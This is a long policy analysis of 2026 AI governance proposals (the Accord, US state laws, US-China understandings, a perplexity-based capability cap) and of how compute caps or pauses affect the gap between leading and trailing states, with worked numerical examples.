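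Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the Accord as self-regulation, which Trump called "morally binding". The Accord mentions future "laws or regulations" only vaguely. Amodei told reporters it was "a start".

### Rules inside the United States

Federal rules add little to the Accord. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order on AI oversight, less than two weeks after postponing the signing of a similar one (O'Brien 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order*). Under the framework that followed, companies may submit advanced models for government testing up to 30 days before release. Like the Accord, the framework is voluntary, and the threshold that decides which models it covers is classified (Goryachev 2026, *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*). A foreign government therefore cannot know which models American officials have examined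 or what they found.

The binding rules come from US states. California already requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and to report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour reporting deadline for developers with more than 500 million dollars in annual revenue, and fines of up to a million dollars for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These laws do not require anyone to stop training, but they make companies publish documents that an official in Nairobi can read, which is more than the Accord does for foreigners.

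The only real restraint of the year also came from Washington. Parekh recalls that in June the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's. This was probably when the Commerce Department moved to bar foreign nationals from two frontier systems. It showed that the US government can stop a release within days, but the people abroad who lost access had no part in the decision.

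Two foreign authorities have some access to American AI companies. The European Commission can demand documents from firms that sell general-purpose models in the European Union, and can evaluate the models itself. It has that power because companies want European customers, and few lagging states have a market large enough to do the same. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested American models before their release since 2024, but only because the companies allow it.

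### Washington and Beijing

Trump rejected global controls on AI but was willing to talk to China. After a summit with Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) had already urged them to define urgent safety concerns and share research. The incident channel places no limits on either country, though it is useful because a swarm of escaped AI agents could easily reach computers in China.

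The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). Trump's phrase at least implies that both countries would accept some limit. Keeping AI under human control is an aim that 22 other governments had already endorsed in September, and a state could endorse it while continuing to train ever larger models.

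Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, reported a more definite agreement that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Neither government put this in a written statement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). In 2024 the White House did at least record in writing that Xi and President Biden wanted humans to control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Other governments cannot hold either country to a spoken agreement that only one side has described.

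### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all nations to agree that humans must always stay in control of AI. Britain will chair the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027 and wants it to adopt a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The Compact would offer lagging states something that no other proposal of the year does if "independent checks" came to mean inspectors from other countries, but it would restate the Accord if the phrase meant auditors hired by the companies.

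Britain has more leverage than most lagging states because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so a British law could reach a frontier laboratory owned by an American company. But Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee had asked for in September, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). He is delaying a law that Britain could pass alone until there is an international agreement, which would need Washington's consent.

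### OpenAI's capability limits and Anthropic's reply

The same day, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman proposed that AI laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a laboratory would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). This proposal is closer to a cap than anything else the companies offered in 2026. It would stop the most advanced laboratories first, since the others would still be below the limit.

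Such limits need a measure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each word, assigns a probability to the word that actually comes next. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of those probabilities, or for N words:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Suppose a model gives the three words of a very short text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, the cube root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is 4. The model was as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower score, so the limit would be a floor that no model may go below. (Real models predict fragments of words, but the arithmetic is the same.)

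Unlike a threshold on training compute, a limit on perplexity does not weaken as training becomes more efficient. But nobody can measure a model's perplexity until at least part of the training is done, whereas an inspector can estimate the FLOP of a planned run from the chips and the time.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Using it as the measure would also push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by earning rewards for completing tasks. This training can make a model much better at breaking into computers, for example, without making it better at predicting ordinary text. Kaplan led a well-known 2020 study of how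 prediction improves with compute, so he has little reason to undervalue the measure.

Outsiders would also struggle to calculate perplexity, because they need the probability the model gave to every word, which companies seldom release for their best models. The test passages must also stay secret, or developers could train on them. Unless foreign officials held the passages and ran the test themselves, they would have to accept whatever figures the companies published.

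### How others read the offers

David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, responded to the calls for a slowdown by saying that companies were already free to slow down. That is true of each company individually, and Altman's remark about rivals is consistent with this. But Sacks's response does not address the pressure that the employees described or the legal risk when competitors slow down together. When the companies signed the Accord, Sacks declared that they were "accepting responsibility". The US government evidently regards the matter as largely settled, so the companies' second step is unlikely to get the official help it needs.

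Chinese critics of Amodei's plan suspect that it is a way to hold China back. Reporting by Mahmood (2026) in *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, a column in Pakistan's *Express Tribune*, supports this suspicion. He writes that some American policymakers want to extend the US lead, which he puts at six to twelve months, to as much as two years before they negotiate. China would then have to settle quickly or face worse terms later.

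Mahmood says that arms control has worked only between equals, or where the weaker side saw that it could not win and accepted a disadvantage. Japan accepted such a disadvantage in 1921, when it agreed to a battle fleet 60 per cent the size of America's, and the American plan would in effect put China in the same position. China might not accept that position for long, since Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would end the naval treaty. But China's leaders have their own reasons to want limits. According to Mahmood, the country's top intelligence official has warned that AI threatens the Communist Party's rule.

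Mahmood also writes that the Accord does not legally bind its signatories and risks being a "convenient cover" for laboratories that want to cut loss-making investment. He cites Anthropic's operating loss of eight billion dollars in 2025. The accusation fits Amodei's proposal better than the Accord, which does not limit spending. If all the leading companies slowed down together, each could buy fewer chips without falling behind the others, which would improve their finances as well as everyone's safety. A lagging state cannot tell from outside whether profit or safety is the stronger motive, but it would need to know only if it had to rely on the companies' goodwill.

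The Toda Peace Institute, replying to an earlier proposal by Amodei, accepts his view of the danger but objects to his choice of partners. It argues that if the risks are as large as he believes, a coalition of democracies cannot govern them alone. The institute wants the UN General Assembly to start work on verification, and would give the states most exposed to biological and cyber risks a central part in setting testing standards. No company or government that made an offer in 2026 has proposed giving those states such a role.

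### The six questions

| Question | Company promises, including the Accord | Rules inside the United States | Understandings between governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | Six companies, morally; Anthropic and OpenAI also promise embedded evaluators | Large developers, under state laws | The United States and China, loosely; G20 members if they adopt the Compact |
| From what baseline? | None; companies keep and improve what they have | None; the laws cover conduct, not capability | None |
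| By what date? | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | From 2026 to 2028, depending on the state | None; Britain chairs the G20 in 2027 |
| Who can check? | Auditors and evaluators whom the companies admit | State officials, and independent auditors in Illinois from 2028 | Nobody; China and the United States have a channel for incidents |
| What follows a default? | Bad publicity, and perhaps a law | Fines, up to a million dollars for a first violation in New York | Nothing |
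| What do the others get? | Safer models, if the promises work | Published safety documents | A hearing at the G20, for its members |

The table has no column for OpenAI's capability limits because no other laboratory has accepted them. As for the last row, Pakistan and Barbados do not belong to the G20, and Kenya is represented there only through the African Union.

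## How a cap on leaders can still protect their existing lead

Nearly every limit that researchers or companies have proposed applies to future models. The MIRI drafts would stop large training runs but let owners keep their chips and existing models, and OpenAI's proposed limits concern models that don't exist yet. A leading state that accepted either would still have its chips, suppliers, trained models, staff, unpublished methods and customers. All of these are useful while a cap lasts, and several would give the state a head start when it ends.

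### Who holds the world's AI compute

Compute is the easiest of these assets to measure. Epoch AI, a research institute, uses customs records and production data to estimate where AI chips go. According to its *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself, which leaves about 18 per cent for everyone else.

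The American share is still rising. According to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data, the United States accounted for 78 per cent of the compute added in the first half of 2026. Other researchers have counted differently.

| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| AI compute since 2022, by destination | 72% | about 10% |
| New AI compute, first half of 2026 | 78% | – |
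| Leading AI chips by owner, end of 2025 | over 70% for five companies alone | just over 5% |
| Large AI clusters by location, March 2025 | about 75% | about 15% |
| Power capacity of AI data centres, 2024 | 67% | – |
| Power capacity of AI data centres, planned for 2030 | 73% | 5% |

The ownership figures come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which leaves out smuggled chips and the cloud computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. The cluster figures come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which notes that a cluster's location does not determine who owns it or may use it. The power figures come from *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026). Its forecast relies on companies' public plans, so it probably undercounts China. It also projects that ten countries will have 93 per cent of the world's capacity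 by 2030. According to Epoch AI, Germany, Japan and France, which used to lead in scientific supercomputing, already play only marginal roles in AI clusters.

何 reports that China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips but only 10 per cent of their computing power, because it relies on weaker chips. China's share would be almost twice as large under a treaty that counted chips as under one that measured computing power in H100-equivalents.

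### What each asset is worth under a cap

When large training runs stop, chips are still used for inference, which means running AI models to answer users' questions, write software and act as agents. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that, for American national security, the real advantage is having about nine times China's compute, not a research lead of a few months. Even if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers in its economy and armed forces.

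Equal restraint in research can widen the leader's advantage. Suppose the United States has 9 units of compute and China has 1. China uses half a unit for research, and the United States limits itself to the same amount. The United States then has 8.5 units left for everything else and China has 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1. Parrack offers this to reassure Americans who fear that slowing down means losing, but it would not reassure a reader in Beijing.

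Something similar can happen inside a single company. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that auditors check how AI companies divide their compute and that companies use most of it for things other than making models more capable. In their illustration, that research falls from 64 to 19 per cent of a company's compute, while the share serving customers rises from 19 to 51 per cent, so the company could serve about 2.7 times as much demand. Prices would probably fall, which would help customers such as a hospital in Nairobi, but the company would also have more income and more dependent customers than before the slowdown.

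When the cap ends, the leader can put its chips back to training at once. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the world scrapped its AI chips and the supply chain behind them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. A state that never had the chips would face much of the same delay when a cap expired.

New chips depend on a few factories and suppliers. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as the American company Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 per cent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast kind mounted beside each processor. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. CNAS (2026), a Washington security think tank, reports that chip production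 already limits the growth of AI compute and that new capacity takes years to build. A government that waited for a cap to end before ordering chips would have to wait behind many earlier orders.

The United States owns few of the factories and depends on companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. Its power over those companies comes from alliances and export rules, so this asset is less secure than chips stored in the United States.

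During a cap, a company can keep earning money from models it has already trained. If the newest of these used more compute than the cap allows, nobody else can lawfully build a rival. The company could also use them to make better models below the limit through distillation, a routine method in which engineers train a small model on the answers of a larger one. A newcomer would have to train its models without this help or rent access to a larger model from a competitor.

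A strong model can also help with research. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that once AI could automate much of AI development, governments would have to control how people ran models as well as how they trained them. Their draft leaves out controls on running models because those would be more intrusive. Amodei says AI has been helping to build its successors since the summer of 2026, so a cap that covers only training may already be out of date.

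Unpublished methods let a leader build more capable models than its rivals under the same compute cap. The compute needed for a given capability falls by about two-thirds a year, so a leader whose secret methods are one year ahead can use 10²⁴ FLOP to make a model that others could match only with 3 × 10²⁴. A single invention can give a larger advantage. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the necessary compute about sevenfold.

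Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that calls for tighter controls on chip sales to China, describes how more compute allows more experiments, which lead to better methods, which in turn get more out of the same compute. Parrack roughly estimates part of this effect, finding that a leading American laboratory with 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart may do research about 1.9 times as fast. That is close to the square root of 3.5, so the advantage in research speed is much smaller than the advantage in compute.

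Staff tend to go where there are more chips. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, published by the Hoover Institution, Dan Wang writes that American laboratories attract many Chinese researchers because they offer higher salaries and much more compute. A cap on training does not send those researchers back. Knowledge is still the hardest of the five assets to keep, because engineers change jobs and methods can be copied. Parrack himself calls the American research lead illusory if China can steal model weights or copy methods. Such leaks help China far more than Barbados, which has no laboratory that could use a stolen method.

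Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. During a cap, the American firms would spend less on training while their sales continued, and they could use the savings to buy chips, retain staff and secure sites with electricity. Meanwhile, foreign businesses would build products on American models, and switching later would cost them money.

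### Five rules applied to an invented case

In this invented example, a leader holds 100 units of compute and a follower holds 20. The table compares five rules on the day they take effect, assuming the follower buys no new chips.

| Rule | Leader | Follower | Ratio | What the leader gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze on new chips | 100 | 20 | 5 to 1 | All growth |
| Cut of half for both | 50 | 10 | 5 to 1 | 50 units |
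| Equal ceiling of 20 | 20 | 20 | 1 to 1 | 80 units |
| Naval-style ratio of 5 to 3 | 33.3 | 20 | 1.7 to 1 | 66.7 units |
| Equal cap on each training run, no limit on chips | 100 | 20 | 5 to 1 | Its largest runs |

The freeze, the equal percentage cut and the cap on training runs all bind the leader but leave it five times as strong as the follower.

The freeze is a larger sacrifice than it looks. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that the world's AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If both states grew at that rate without an agreement, the leader would have 330 units after a year and the follower 66. In a one-year freeze, the leader therefore forgoes 230 units and the follower 46.

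A freeze could even make the ratio worse if the follower obtained some of its chips illegally. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 (plausible range 290,000 to 1.6 million), roughly a third of the country's compute. If a third of the follower's 20 units were smuggled and the treaty recognised only lawful chips, its allowance would fall to 13.3 units and the ratio would rise to 7.5 to 1.

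Suppose the leader has 100 units of compute, the follower has 20, and each training run permitted under the cap uses 10. After one run each, the leader has 90 units free and the follower has 10, a ratio of 9 to 1. The leader could instead train ten permitted models at once and keep the best, while the follower could train only two. The leader can also keep buying chips. Epoch AI finds that most AI compute probably does not go to the leading laboratories, so a limit on their largest runs would probably not affect most of the world's chips.

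Hughes based the ratio of 5 to 3 on existing strength, and the same method would give these two states a ratio of 5 to 1, which is less generous to the follower. A follower with a fifth of the leader's compute would need something else to bargain with. The two states could also reach 5 to 3 if the leader stayed at 100 and the follower could build up to 60. That would be easier for the leader to accept, but it would add to the world's total compute.

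Only the equal ceiling removes the gap in chips, and it would require the leader to give up four-fifths of its stock. The leader would still have its trained models, methods and customers.

A third state that starts with nothing stays at zero under a freeze or a cut by half. The naval ratio gives it no allowance unless it is one of the parties. The equal ceiling and the cap on training runs allow it to build, though it would still have to find a seller.

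In January 2025 the Biden administration published an allocation rule for AI chips, the AI Diffusion Framework, which capped the advanced chips that most countries could buy and required large American cloud companies to keep at least half of their AI compute at home. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* infers that Washington wanted to keep the training of frontier models in the United States and among trusted partners, and to make other countries dependent on American infrastructure before China could offer an alternative. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025. The rule capped only the followers, so it was not restraint by a leader, but it shows that a leader setting limits alone is inclined to set them in its own favor.

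The baseline date also matters. Anthropic argues that safety talks with China go best when the United States has a large advantage, and that policy might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. If a treaty then set allowances by existing holdings, widening the lead before the talks would permanently entitle the United States to a larger allowance. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to refuse any slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place, and proposes that Washington threaten to throttle trade to secure a mutual deal.

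### Larger cuts for larger holders

A treaty could work like an income tax with a tax-free band. If each state kept its first 20 units and gave up 60 per cent of anything above that, a leader with 100 units would fall to 52 and a follower with 20 would stay at 20. The ratio between them would drop from 5:1 to 2.6:1. By the square-root rule that Parrack's figures suggest, the leader's advantage in research speed would fall from about 2.2 times to 1.6.

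The leader loses 48 units, far more than it would have lost by destroying a token number of chips in front of inspectors. But its companies could avoid the loss by moving four fifths of the chips to four allied countries in equal shares, leaving five holders with 20 units each and nobody owing anything. Counting chips by owner would stop that, but companies can also rent computing power. Epoch AI notes that present American rules generally let Chinese customers use cloud computing outside China. A limit on what a country owns therefore does little to limit what it can use.

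If a scale applied to companies, very few of them would fiercely resist it. At the end of 2025, Google alone held computing power equivalent to about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world's total and about five times as much as all Chinese companies combined.

### Restrictions on models above the cap

In 2023, Miotti proposed making owners withdraw every model trained above the ceiling. This would completely remove the advantage of grandfathered models, but users would lose those models, including users in poor countries.

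Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest a milder limit in *How to pace the US frontier*, for safety reasons and not to help other states. After training a model, a company would have to wait, perhaps nine months, before using it to automate AI research. Wang puts the American lead over China at six to nine months. If only American companies had to wait, their research would rely on models about as good as the newest Chinese ones. If Chinese companies had to wait too, the gap would stay the same.

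Without inspectors inside, a company could easily evade the limit, because this research takes place on private computers. Auditors would need to judge which conversations between an engineer and a model count as AI research, and plenty of ordinary programming would be hard to classify. A company could also distil a new model into a smaller one and dispute the smaller model's age.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) examine how well auditors could check a related limit, on the share of compute used to make models more capable. They conclude that their basic method would not withstand determined cheating, but that extra measures could hold the error to about 6 per cent. In the invented case, 6 per cent of the leader's compute is 6 units, nearly a third of the follower's total.

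### Shared access and shared methods

Leaders could open the capped models to everyone on the same terms. Lifland and colleagues would require companies to devote a minimum share of compute, for example 70 per cent, to outside customers. Their rule reserves nothing for lagging states, so a company could meet it entirely with customers in New York and London.

Guaranteed access at a regulated price would be a modest burden for the leader, since running a model for one more user costs little compared with training it. But a provider can slow the service, offer a weaker version abroad or put foreign users last in the queue. It can also switch the service off, as happened to foreign users of two American systems in June 2026. Handing over copies of the weights would prevent that, but it would also let many more people steal or misuse them.

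Access to methods would do more for a state with its own engineers. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario by Larsen, Dean, Lifland and others, proposes that governments delay superintelligence until 2040, make all AI research public and let dozens of companies worldwide catch up with the leaders. Of all these plans, it takes the most from those ahead. It also conflicts with the MIRI agreement's limits on research into efficient training. Once everyone had the best methods, inspectors would have to find even quite small clusters. Companies could also formally comply while leaving their most valuable techniques unwritten, known only to their employees.

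### Compute set aside for other states

Giving chips away changes the ratio more than destroying them. If the leader scraps 20 of its 100 units, it has 80 against the follower's 20, or 4 to 1. If it gives those 20 units to the follower, the follower has 40 and the ratio is 2 to 1. The same gift would take a state with no chips to 20 units.

The world's total compute would not fall, so this remedy suits a cap on training better than a plan to reduce that total. Inspectors would have to watch more sites, and domestic users would also compete for the chips. CNAS wants the United States to put every scarce chip to its highest-value use, and asks Congress to spend more on compute for American researchers, who may be priced out as prices rise.

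A leader could technically keep such a promise by donating its oldest chips. A rule that counted donations in H100-equivalents would only partly prevent this, since old chips also use more electricity for the same work. More likely, the leader would offer time on machines in its own data centres, where it could see what foreign scientists were doing and cut them off in a dispute.

Chips on the recipient's soil are harder to take back. Under *AI 2040*, each great power would deliberately place data centres where the other could destroy them, such as Chinese ones in Canada and American ones in Mongolia. The aim is deterrence, but a host country would also gain some leverage over the power whose data centres it holds. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the plan treats sovereign states as convenient geography. He also thinks that such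 exposed and valuable sites would tempt governments to seize or sabotage them in a crisis, or to strike first. His objection is strong against data centres meant as hostages, but weaker against a university cluster in Kenya that no great power depends on.

### An expiry date

The non-nuclear states lost their leverage when they made the Non-Proliferation Treaty permanent in 1995, so giving a cap on AI an end date has some appeal. The leader would no longer be assured that nobody could ever lawfully overtake it, but everyone would lose some safety, because the danger may not have passed by that date. Scher and colleagues prefer conditions to dates. They suggest lifting the restrictions after researchers have spent years successfully solving alignment problems, experts agree on the methods, and a cautious, internationally monitored project exists. Those conditions make sense for safety, but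 under their agreement the United States and China would decide whether the conditions had been met.

An expiry date alone also does little to narrow the gap. When the freeze in the invented case lapses, the leader still has 100 units and the follower 20. The leader's companies could use the last year to sign contracts for chips and power and to prepare training data, none of which breaks a rule on training. To narrow the gap, the cap needs a schedule that lets the follower build during the term, say to 60 units, while the leader stays at 100. The two leaders could still agree to renew the cap against everyone else's wishes, unless renewal needed a wider vote.

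### When the inequality is worth accepting

Many supporters of a cap would answer that it shouldn't be judged by whether it distributes compute fairly, because a lagging state gains from any rule that prevents a catastrophe, even one that leaves it far behind. Scher and colleagues add that inequality could be much worse than a frozen ratio of 5 to 1. If a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed the company, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world.

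A freeze should also be compared with what would happen without one. The American share of new compute is rising without any treaty. Anthropic cites an estimate that tighter export controls would give the United States about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. A follower that rejects a freeze at 7 to 1 may be behind by 11 to 1 a few years later. Leaders may also refuse any terms more generous to followers. Mahmood finds no historical case in which two unequal states agreed to limit a critical technology and the stronger gave up its overall advantage.

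The reply is much weaker if the cap does not prevent the catastrophe. If models already in use are dangerous, for example because they can break into large numbers of computers, a ban on new training protects the lead but leaves much of the danger in place. Lagging states would then accept inequality in return for very little.

Safety is also a weak reason to preserve the leader's advantage where the leader could narrow the gap without adding to the risk. Guaranteed access to a model that companies already sell to the public makes nobody less safe, and neither do votes on renewing the cap. Inequalities in chips and methods are easier to justify, because spreading either widely could help someone build the system that the cap forbids.

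Intentions also matter. Parrack suggests that the United States could set its research spending at twice China's, let its lead grow, and put the rest of its compute into safety, security and deployment. This slowdown might still reduce the danger for everyone. But the United States would be choosing the size of the gap, so it could not credibly tell Pakistan's foreign minister that the gap was an unfortunate side effect.

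## Whether a pause lets trailing states catch up

A pause stops only the companies that observe it, so if the leaders stop and everyone else carries on, the gap between their models should shrink. McBride and Thierer fear this outcome, though a lagging state might hope for it. How far the gap would shrink depends on how wide it is now and how fast the followers can progress without the leaders' work to build on.

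### How wide the gap is

Researchers usually measure the gap in time. They take a trailing model's score on a set of tests and count the days since a leading model first scored as well. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) did this for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. On 3 December the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337 on an index kept by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier.

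Other estimates use different tests and compare different groups. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, ran its own tests on the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR data to compare the length of tasks models can finish. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, gave his estimate at a forum reported in The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). Chris McGuire gave his in a Council on Foreign Relations interview, *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026).

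| Source | Date | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to 2025 | Best American and best Chinese models | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| CAISI | April 2026 | American frontier and DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | From January 2026 | Best closed and best open-weight models | 4 months on average |
| Council on Foreign Relations | July 2026 | United States and China | 6 to 8 months |
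| Mozilla | September 2026 | Closed and open-weight models | 4.4 months |
| The Harvard Crimson | October 2026 | United States and China | About 6 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Best public model and best Chinese open-weight model | 93 days |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Best public model and best American open-weight model | 177 days |

Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that until July, American officials and executives had taken comfort in estimates that the US led by six to twelve months. Then Moonshot released Kimi K3, the predecessor of the model that Raschka measured.

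Press reports often give the gap as a percentage, which makes it look much smaller. Stanford University's AI Index put the best American model 2.7 per cent ahead of the best Chinese one in spring 2026, according to Caixin Global (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 9 per cent in May and 6 per cent in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, reported a gap of about 3 per cent.

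Such percentages depend on where a scale starts. The leading models stood near 159 on Epoch AI's index in April, and the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. A 3 per cent gap on that index would be nearly five points, or about four months of progress at that rate.

### What the measurements miss

How far a model trails can vary widely by skill. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out in July, by Raschka's measure. It had already beaten the best American models in one test of front-end coding, which builds the part of software that users see. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government testers, found it "significantly below" the latest models at cyberattacks. It scored 32.2 per cent overall, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the top American models, according to Shen's *China’s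 Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). McGuire reads that result as a lag of about six months.

The tests also cover only models that outsiders can use. Raschka warns that American laboratories may have reached a given score months earlier with a private model, which would make the true gap wider. According to Anthropic, Chinese laboratories have begun to keep their best models closed, so a comparison based on open weights may make China look further behind than it is. Nobody outside the companies can tell which error is larger.

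Forecasts from such data have a poor record. In June, *Prediction* (Dborin, 2026) extended the trend on one Artificial Analysis index and projected that open models would draw level with closed ones on 3 December 2026. On that day, Raschka's measure, which uses a related index, still showed a three-month gap. Dborin had expected a gap to remain. Across 18 separate benchmarks, he found that the average lag had stayed just under five months and that much of the apparent catching up came from coding.

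Mozilla's figures could lead to the same mistake. They show that the task length open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed ones. At those rates, open models would catch up in under eleven months. One reason for caution, given in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), is that each benchmark suits models of a particular era, so no single set of benchmarks can measure the gap over several years.

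### Where a follower's speed comes from

Followers get help most easily from published research. A leader may run fifty experiments to find one that works, but a follower that reads the paper needs to run only that one.

Distillation, or training on another model's answers, saves more. McGuire describes companies that send a rival's model hundreds of thousands or millions of questions and use the replies as training data. This replaces an expensive part of training at almost no cost, but the copier still needs its own base model and a great many chips. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accuse Chinese companies of doing this through fake accounts, and the White House says Moonshot did it for K3.

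McGuire points out that K3 often identifies itself as Claude. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the internet contains a lot of text that Claude wrote, and any model trained on it might pick up the name. He also mentions strong similarities of language, which are harder to explain this way. Anthropic competes with Moonshot and wants stricter controls, so its account should be read with some caution. Still, that account quotes a former researcher at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, who called distillation a shortcut that lets firms avoid building their own data.

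Released weights help anyone who wants to start from a finished model. At present this mostly means starting from a Chinese model, since the United States is partly a follower in open-weight models, and its best one trails Kimi K3.1 Pro by nearly three months.

Trailing states can buy, smuggle or rent chips. According to the White House, Moonshot trained K3 on banned American chips in Thailand. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that the Chinese companies Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models in South-East Asian data centres, which American rules allow. Sullivan said that China makes about 4 per cent as many chips as Nvidia, but that smuggling and remote access bring the effective figure closer to 40 per cent.

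*Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that national chip totals matter less than whether China can gather enough chips in one laboratory to match a leading training run, which it estimated would take around 100,000.

If the leaders paused, trailing states would stop getting new papers and better models to copy, though they would still have the existing ones. Their supply of chips might even improve, because cloud companies that lost American training contracts would have capacity to rent to others.

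### Three cases from a seven-month gap

Suppose the leader is seven months ahead and stops making more capable models for a year. If we count progress in months, a follower at full speed makes one month of progress every month.

In the first case the follower advances independently. It draws level after seven months and is five months ahead when the pause ends.

In the second case the follower slows as there is less to copy. A simple way to model this is to split its speed into a share *s* that it produces itself and a remainder that shrinks with the gap:

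speed = s + (1 − s) × (gap in months ÷ 7)

With a gap of seven months, the follower's speed is 1, so it kept pace with the leader before the pause. If *s* is one half, its speed falls to three-quarters when the gap has halved and to one half when the two are level, so it needs 9.7 months to catch up instead of the seven it would need at a constant speed of 1. If *s* is four-fifths, so that only a fifth of the follower's speed is its own, it needs 14 months and is still slightly behind after a year.

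In the third case, the leader keeps gathering chips and ideas during the pause. At recent rates, compute grows about 3.3 times in a year, and better methods cut the compute needed for the same result to a third. A leader that kept pace with both trends through a one-year pause could therefore put roughly ten times as much effective compute into its first training run afterward. It would not recover the whole lost year, because some lessons come only from building large models. The last column below assumes that it recovers nine months immediately.

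| Follower | After 6 months | After 12 months | Once the leader has jumped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advances independently | 1 month behind | 5 months ahead | 4 months behind |
| Half its speed is its own | 2.1 months behind | 1.1 months ahead | 7.9 months behind |
| A fifth of its speed is its own | 2.7 months behind | 0.5 months behind | 9.5 months behind |

In the two lower rows, the leader ends up further ahead than it began. A lagging state would gain little lasting benefit from a year of catching up unless the agreement also limited what the leader could stockpile.

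If the leader slows to half speed instead of stopping, an independent follower catches up in 14 months. A follower that gets half its speed from its own work and the rest from copying the leader never fully catches up, because it slows to the leader's pace as it approaches. Its gap is three months after one year and a little over one month after two. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes Amodei's argument that democracies can slow down only by the size of their lead over projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party. That limit is correct for a fully independent follower but too strict for one that copies.

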